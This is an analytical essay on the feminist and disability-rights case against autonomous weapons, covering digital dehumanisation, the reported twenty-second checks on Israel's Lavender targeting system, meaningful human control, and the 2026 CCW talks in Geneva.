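The campaign was using the phrase by 2021. In that year's article *Digital Dehumanisation*, Isabelle Jones linked autonomous weapons to facial recognition and predictive policing, and called on states to prohibit weapons that use sensors to target people. Shoker spoke on the campaign's panel in June 2021. Stop Killer Robots' summary of the event, *RightsCon*, traces the idea to a blog post by the software engineer Laura Nolan, another panellist. The idea was a central theme of the campaign's 2023 conference in Costa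 Rica, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*. Soon afterwards more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which refers to preventing "further dehumanization of warfare". WILPF (2024) told a conference in Austria that an intersectional perspective was important because of the sorting and categorising of people.

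The definition is broad. A bank that refuses someone a loan because of a credit score has reduced that person to data and harmed them, so the term alone can't explain what would be special about a weapon. The breadth also helps the campaign, because the definition covers software that advises a human, which the definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out.

### A weapon that makes no mistakes

Muñoz would object even to a weapon that attacked only people whom an army may lawfully attack, never made a mistake and worked equally well on everyone. The man in Cameroon, wheelchair users and civilian men would be safe from such a weapon. But a robot, "no matter how advanced," can't understand what it means to take a life, she told the Nobel Women's Initiative.

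Some of the other harms she describes would also remain. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite research by Baraa Shiban and Camilla Molyneux on drone attacks in Yemen, where survivors described constant fear, children who had stopped going to school, and women who blamed miscarriages on the stress. People living under a perfect weapon might be just as afraid, since they couldn't know it was perfect. Even if the weapon were equally accurate for everyone it scanned, it could still be deployed only over poor countries.

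A further argument, separate from these harms, is about dignity. To kill someone rightly, a person must consider whether this particular human being has to die. The weapon can't do that because it doesn't understand death, and whoever launched it didn't because they didn't know whom it would find. Someone therefore dies because a set of readings matched a profile, without anyone having considered whether they had to. In Jones's words, people "wouldn't be seen by killer robots — they would be processed". Moisés Vinacudo, a leader of the Murui Muina people in Colombia, similarly argues in the 2022 article that a machine can't understand what a death does to the identity of a community.

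The obvious objection is that much human killing is no more dignified. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't know who is there, and nobody on the crew considers whether a particular person has to die. One reply is to condemn some of those methods too, which should come easily to Muñoz after her years of work against mines and cluster munitions. But few people would condemn all artillery, so the argument needs something else to set autonomous weapons apart. The best candidate is mercy. According to a passage that Human Rights Watch quoted in 2023, such weapons can't consider "whether there is no other way out". A soldier can decide not to shoot an enemy whom the law would let him shoot, for instance because the man is half-dressed and running away. An artillery crew seldom gets that chance, but a soldier who can see his target does, and replacing him with a machine would remove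 it.

Soldiers who can see their victims aren't always merciful. Those behind Colombia's false positives dealt with their victims in person and still killed them. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, distinguishes animalistic dehumanization, which works through contempt and disgust, from mechanistic dehumanization, which treats people as objects and works through indifference. A victim would not clearly be better off with a killer who despised him than with a machine that felt nothing.

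Campaigners also claim that reducing people to data makes killing psychologically easier. Lushenko says that nobody has tested this properly. In earlier survey experiments, he and his colleagues found that changing a target's skin colour, sex or location did not increase Americans' support for drone strikes. Support was highest among people who were told none of these details, which suggests that knowing something about the target makes people more reluctant. This modestly supports the campaigners' claim, though the experiments surveyed the public and not operators. The dignity argument could still hold if tests found no psychological effect, because it concerns what the victim is owed and not how the attacker feels.

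A harder objection is that insisting on soldiers for the sake of dignity could kill more civilians. Suppose soldiers attacking a village would kill thirty civilians by mistake and the perfect weapon would kill none. Requiring soldiers would then lead to thirty civilian deaths in order to protect the dignity of people who are mostly combatants. Muñoz dealt with a version of this at the 2025 panel recorded by Computer Says Maybe. She said diplomats from several countries kept telling campaigners that AI would protect civilians, but that a government that wanted to protect civilians could do it without AI, and that Israel could start in Gaza. This is a persuasive reason to distrust those governments, but it doesn't answer the thought experiment, in which the weapon does save the thirty civilians.

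A defender of the dignity argument could say that some methods are wrong however many lives they save, as most people think torture is. That position is coherent, but it places a heavy burden on the thirty. The argument seems strong enough to count against autonomous weapons when the casualty numbers are close or unknown, as they are now, but too weak to settle the matter if the weapons turned out to be far safer for civilians. It also applies equally to every victim, so it can't support Muñoz's claim that some groups would suffer more.

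### Lavender and the twenty-second check

According to Muñoz, people in Gaza are reduced to data even though a soldier formally makes the decision. Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now told the same panel that Lavender scores Palestinians from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to Hamas. A second system, called Where's Daddy?, tracks the people on the resulting list until they enter their family homes, where bombs kill them and their relatives.

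The twenty-second figure that Muñoz cited comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, which had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike. This was the officer's account of their own routine, though Muñoz presented it as an average. Abraham's sources also said that a sample check had found Lavender wrong about one time in ten. On a list of 37,000 people, that would be about 3,700 mistakes. At twenty seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about five working weeks.

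According to Abraham's sources, human reviewers spent the twenty seconds mainly checking that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass this check every time. The human check was itself a form of gender profiling, and it did not protect the group Chandler had warned about three years earlier.

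The Israeli military disputed the account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack was lawful. The last claim and the officer's story could both be true if the army required an examination but officers, with dozens of names to review in a day, spent only twenty seconds on each.

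In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database. As of that May, it listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. If the list was close to complete, about five in six of the dead were civilians. The military said that figures in the report were incorrect. The figures cover the whole war, so even if they are right, they can't show how many people died because of Lavender. The officers had told Abraham that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. Under such a rule, a great many civilians would die even if Lavender had identified every target correctly.

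Lavender is good evidence that a human in the process may control very little. It's weaker evidence about how autonomous weapons would perform, because people chose to strike targets in their homes and decided how many relatives could die.

### Which humans are in control

More time would not necessarily have helped. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International described checkpoints in Hebron where a facial recognition system called Red Wolf shows soldiers a green, yellow or red light for each Palestinian who wants to pass. Even a soldier who has watched the same resident go through every day will turn her back if the system doesn't recognise her. The soldiers had the time and knowledge to overrule the system but didn't want the responsibility, and some have testified that they prefer to leave the judgement to it.

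Feminist scholars have asked who the "human" in meaningful human control is. Kanetake examines the question through liberal, critical race and postmodern feminism, and finds that negotiators have relied on the phrase without much thought about which people control these weapons and which are absent. The liberal criticism is the easiest to act on. According to UNIDIR's factsheet, women are a third of the diplomats at arms control meetings and men are 92% of software professionals, and governments and companies could change both figures. But a woman given twenty seconds to approve a target has no more control than a man given the same time. *Reframing Security in the Age of Militarized AI* (2026) goes further, arguing partly from Latin American experience of militarised government that legal and technical safeguards are insufficient for both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems,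 because they leave the underlying ideas about security unexamined.

Some of Chandler's cadets programmed their tanks to turn away from the civilian balloons, and others let theirs attack civilians freely. Every cadet was in control of the tank. A commander with plenty of time and a full understanding of the weapon could likewise decide that all young men in a district are targets. Meaningful human control, as the campaign defines it, would not by itself rule that out.

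## Weapons, violence against women and the feminist case for a ban

Muñoz would expect autonomous weapons to harm women even if engineers removed every bias from the software. She told the Nobel Women's Initiative that societies with more weapons have more violence against women because "the men hold the power and they hold the weapons". She and Díaz think that ideals of violent masculinity sustain demand for arms, and that autonomous weapons would soon spread from armies to police forces, border guards and criminals.

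### Masculinity and the demand for weapons

Muñoz and Díaz apply Acheson's link between masculinity and arms especially to weapons that put distance between attacker and victim. The link fits such weapons poorly, because if men want weapons to prove their courage, a machine that fights while its owner stays safe does little to show it. Conway's account fits these weapons better. She argues that governments associate masculinity with reason, strength and dominance, and dismiss empathy and concern for vulnerable bodies as feminine. An autonomous weapon appeals to people who think this way because it dominates without feeling anything. Conway doesn't claim that only men hold these ideals, and she quotes bell hooks on the militarism of white women.

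Both versions of the argument compete with more ordinary explanations. A remotely piloted drone is useless once the enemy jams its radio link, so an army that keeps losing drones to jamming wants some that can finish an attack alone. Governments also buy weapons because they fear that their rivals will. An all-female cabinet would have the same two reasons. When Muñoz discussed in 2025 why states wouldn't negotiate, she mentioned economic and geopolitical interests, not masculinity. The argument seems to explain why officials treat disarmament as naive better than it explains why an army orders a particular weapon.

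### From handguns to autonomous weapons

Muñoz and Díaz write that research has amply shown that wider availability of weapons means more violence against girls and women. They cite nothing for this claim, but there is good evidence for a narrower one. In 2003 the American researcher Jacquelyn Campbell and her colleagues compared women whose partners had killed them with women whose partners had abused but not killed them. An abuser's access to a gun was associated with about five times the risk that the woman would be killed.

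Their own example is Mexico, with figures from an article by Estefanía Vela in the magazine Nexos. Between 2007 and 2018, killings of women with guns rose by 200% in the victims' homes and by 500% in public places. These percentages are given without counts, and they start from an unusually peaceful year. Mexico's statistics agency recorded about 8,900 homicides of all kinds in 2007 and about 36,700 in 2018, roughly four times as many. Gun killings of women therefore grew more slowly than homicide in general at home, where they tripled, and faster in public. The figures also cover killings rather than guns, so they can't show that a greater supply of guns caused the rise. They fit better with another claim in the same chapter, that violence against women grows with militarisation, organised crime and impunity.

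Muñoz and Díaz cite the Geneva Declaration's 2008 report on armed violence as finding that in Rio de Janeiro, young men are 24 times as likely as women to die from armed violence, and men aged 15 to 29 are twice as likely as the rest of the population. These two numbers can hardly both be right. Women make up about three-fifths of the rest of the population, so for its average rate to be half the young men's, boys and older men would have to die at about 29 times the women's rate, which is higher than the young men's rate. Perhaps the second comparison was originally with men of all ages, which would explain the discrepancy. Either way, most of the dead are men, as Muñoz and Díaz acknowledge. This supports their view that violent masculinity harms men too, but it doesn't show that women suffer most.

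More autonomous weapons might not lead to more killings of women, even if more guns do. A handgun is cheap, easy to hide and within reach during an argument. A man who intends to kill his wife already knows who she is and where to find her, so a machine that searches for targets offers him little. Muñoz and Díaz suggest that civilians could easily copy the weapons and that men would use them to control women. This is the weakest part of the argument as a prediction about violence in the home.

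The argument is more convincing for a woman who has left her partner. A small drone that could recognise her face might kill her outside her workplace while the man who sent it had an alibi in another city. Muñoz and Díaz mention impunity, and autonomy would add to it here because investigators would have to connect the man to the drone. Organised criminals could use the same method against journalists and witnesses. Mexican cartels already drop explosives from commercial drones, so they could plausibly want better ones.

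The spread to police forces is easier to believe, because it has happened with other weapons. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues point to American police departments that acquired military equipment, and to a semi-autonomous machine-gun robot that Israel deployed on the Gaza border in 2021. They say that use by police and armed groups needs further research. Police use also creates a legal problem for the campaign, because the CCW deals with armed conflict, and a treaty from that forum might leave a government free to use autonomous weapons against demonstrators or migrants. Besides a treaty, Muñoz and Díaz ask for national laws, which could close that gap.

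### The argument from feminist foreign policy

Muñoz and Díaz's broader case for a ban comes from feminist foreign policy. Its first premise is that a government should judge a weapon by what it does to the most vulnerable people. One needn't be a feminist to accept this premise, which resembles the familiar idea that we should judge a society by how it treats its worst-off members.

They then ask whom autonomous weapons would favour, and answer that it is "obviously" not the most vulnerable. Conway similarly expects rich countries to develop the weapons and use them in poor ones. This is plausible for a rich country's drone campaign over a poor one, but much less obvious for a country under invasion. Ukrainians who can't flee because of a disability have as much reason as anyone to want the Russian army stopped, and cheap autonomous drones might help. Muñoz could answer that Russia would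 use them too, and that the people who can't flee would be the first to suffer. Which effect is larger depends on the war, so applying the standard doesn't lead to the same conclusion everywhere.

The last premise is that governments should prefer negotiation to new arms and spend the money on social needs. Muñoz and Díaz, writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, asked whether the money for weapons research wouldn't do more good in health, education and pandemic prevention. Conway wants governments to move money from defence to housing, food, schools and healthcare. This is an argument against nearly all new weapons, and autonomous ones may be a poor example, because armies want them partly to save money and a government that gave them up might hire more soldiers instead.

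The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy has made its case against autonomous weapons three times, and its demands have changed. The first version, a short briefing titled *Feminist Foreign Policy and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), argues for a pre-emptive ban. It objects that the weapons reinforce a security policy built on threats, make killing abstract for those who order it, and would carry their makers' biases. Conway repeated the demand for a ban at the end of every chapter in 2020, and added the danger to men whom armies assume to be fighters, the risk of sexual violence, and the use of weapons to control poor countries.

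Provan (2025), in *Militarising Artificial Intelligence*, turns from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems, chiefly those that Israel has used in Gaza. Provan's long-term demand goes further than the earlier versions did, asking states to refrain from using AI in the military domain, above all in decisions about force. The short-term demands are weaker than before. States should reduce bias in the software, review attacks afterwards, stop testing experimental systems in war zones, and even use AI to protect civilians. The Centre's change of approach is understandable, because armies already use these systems and it is too late for a pre-emptive ban. But a government could adopt the short-term measures and then cite them as a reason to keep the systems for good.

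Provan's list also includes support for survivors. Muñoz helped to get such support into the cluster munitions treaty, but the talks on autonomous weapons have largely neglected it.

### What feminist governments have done

Feminist foreign policies have not reliably led governments to support a treaty. According to Conway, eight countries had engaged with such policies to some degree by 2020: Sweden, Canada, France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Mexico, Spain and Luxembourg. Of these, only Mexico was on Human Rights Watch's list at the time of thirty states that supported a ban. Mexico had called for a ban before it announced its feminist foreign policy in 2020, so the policy can't have been the cause. The list also included Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See, which are not known for feminist diplomacy. Sweden, which launched the first feminist foreign policy in 2014, abandoned it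 in 2022.

Canada's prime minister told his foreign minister in 2019 to work towards a ban. Yet on Computer Says Maybe in 2025, Muñoz named Canada, France and Germany among the governments that block progress more quietly than Russia, Israel and the United States. She said the quieter governments claim they would like to consider a treaty but need a panel of experts first, then say three years later that there isn't enough evidence, and blame Russia outside the meeting. She wants campaigners to attend the responsible AI conferences where France and Canada present themselves as leaders, and to read the two countries' disarmament statements back to them.

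This is one side's account of the talks, and those governments would no doubt describe their caution differently. A defender of feminist foreign policy might say, perhaps rightly, that those governments never really adopted it. But then voters can learn very little from the label about what a government will do in Geneva.

### Would precise weapons spare civilians?

The main argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians. A frightened soldier shoots early because waiting could get him killed, but a machine can wait, and it doesn't get tired or want revenge. Provan reports that advocates also expect machines to be more objective and to follow humanitarian law more strictly.

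Muñoz and Díaz cite Colombia's Observatory of Memory and Conflict, which counted 215,005 civilians and 46,813 combatants killed between 1958 and 2018, so at least 82% of the dead were civilians. They use the figure to show who suffers most in war. A supporter of autonomous weapons could use it to show how badly people do at sparing civilians. But many of those civilians were killed deliberately, and more accurate weapons wouldn't have saved them.

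Muñoz made a similar point in 2025, when she replied that Israel could protect civilians in Gaza without any AI. She called the opposing claim an insult to Palestinians and to logic. But some governments do try to spare civilians, and they might save lives with a better weapon.

Figures in Provan suggest a better reply. A former chief of Israel's general staff said that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before. An army can use a gain like that to check each target more carefully or to attack more often. If it attacks more often, civilian deaths can rise even as each strike becomes more precise. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill five civilians each. A new weapon kills only one civilian per strike but lets the army carry out 1,000 strikes. If it does, the total rises from 500 deaths to 1,000. The technology doesn't make this inevitable,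 and Provan wants armies to spend the time they save on pauses and closer review. But an army that buys a faster system probably intends to attack more often.

Some supporters add that robots would reduce sexual violence in war. Conway replies that a robot has no conscience and would carry out any order, including one to commit sexual violence. This may be true of some future robot, but the weapons under discussion are mostly drones, missiles and guns, which can't rape anyone. They also can't occupy a town, so the soldiers who might commit rape would still be there.

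### Who takes part in the talks

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues want the people most at risk to have a place in the negotiations. For disabled people, this demand has a legal basis in Article 4(3) of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which obliges states to consult them closely and involve them actively in decisions, particularly through their own organisations. They argue that this has not happened in the CCW talks. Even in discussions of ethics, most speakers come from defence, diplomacy, companies and universities, and few are from the Global South. Besides an invitation, people need accessible meetings and money to attend.

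Consultation could supply information that the usual participants lack. During its 2014 operation in Gaza, Israel warned residents of bombings by telephone and with leaflets dropped from the air. According to a report that Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite, 23 people with disabilities died in the operation and about 50 were injured, partly because the warnings were less accessible to them. A deaf resident could have explained that a phone call, which an officer might count as a precaution, doesn't warn someone who can't hear it.

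Stop Killer Robots also had to deal with inequalities within the campaign, and in 2020 it formed a working group to advise its steering committee on structural inequality. SGI (2020), a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the coalition, names Muñoz, Hayley Ramsay-Jones and Thompson Chengeta as the founding members.

Attending a meeting doesn't guarantee influence. At the 2025 panel, Muñoz said she had stayed away from a UN disarmament institute's Microsoft-funded conference on military AI. She didn't want to be there, and she feared that if she criticised the company alone, the organisers might throw her out and never let her back.

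Campaigners cannot know in advance what the affected groups would say. A disabled woman in Kharkiv might want Ukraine to have more autonomous drones. If participation is a right, she has that right whatever her opinion, and her participation may not help the case for a ban.

### "A treaty is premature"

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues argue that remote warfare already shows what autonomous weapons would do. They are answering states, including Australia, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, that called a treaty premature because nobody yet knew. Their main example is the drone war in Yemen, where people couldn't know when an attack would come or whom it would hit. Survivors there described constant fear, as well as frustration and apathy that had driven some people to suicide. Mothers described insomnia and depression in young children. Autonomous weapons would be just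 as remote and unpredictable, so the authors expect at least as much harm to mental health. The Yemen research did not look at disabled people separately, but the authors assume the effects on them were at least as bad.

This is a fair answer to the claim that the consequences are unknowable. But the authors admit that they can't know whether any of the weapons in Yemen were fully autonomous, and people probably controlled most of them. The evidence therefore shows how drones harm the people living beneath them, whether a person or a machine chooses the target, but not that removing the operator makes the harm worse. A ban on autonomous weapons also wouldn't apply to drones with operators.

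A better answer is that a ban works best before armies depend on the weapon. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, under the same Geneva convention, before armies used them widely. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues come close to this argument when they call for new law before autonomous weapons "start to take lives". Without such law, the states that now call a treaty premature could next say that it is too late for one.

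### From a ban to a two-part treaty

In 2020 Muñoz and Díaz asked states to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons" through a new treaty and national laws. Two years later Díaz Figueroa and colleagues argued for a legally binding instrument. On Computer Says Maybe in 2025, Muñoz said she wanted a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons and also regulate the use of AI in weapon systems. Regulation matters because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender. Latin American and Caribbean governments had already called for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations in the Belén Communiqué of 2023.

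Muñoz's wording is still very broad. A literal ban on autonomous weapons would include air defence systems that select and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, although these protect civilians and don't target people. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit systems that lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to regulate the rest. This fits most of Muñoz's arguments better than her own wording. A weapon that doesn't target people can't mistake a crutch for a rifle or class every young man as a fighter. It could still kill a family in a lorry that it mistook for a military one, so such systems would still need regulation.

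The text that CCW experts worked on in 2026 mentions mitigating bias, a problem that Muñoz and others had raised for years as a reason not to build the weapons. But a government could meet a duty to mitigate bias by testing the software on more kinds of people, and still deploy the weapon. The duty would be more effective if it also limited how much error rates could differ between groups.

On 21 November 2026 the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft the text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The CCW works by consensus, so either country could block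 a treaty there.

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions ran into the same obstacle. Willing states negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't bind some of the countries most likely to build them, though it could cover police and border forces as well as armies. It would also test Muñoz's complaint about France and Canada, because they could no longer blame Russia if they didn't sign.
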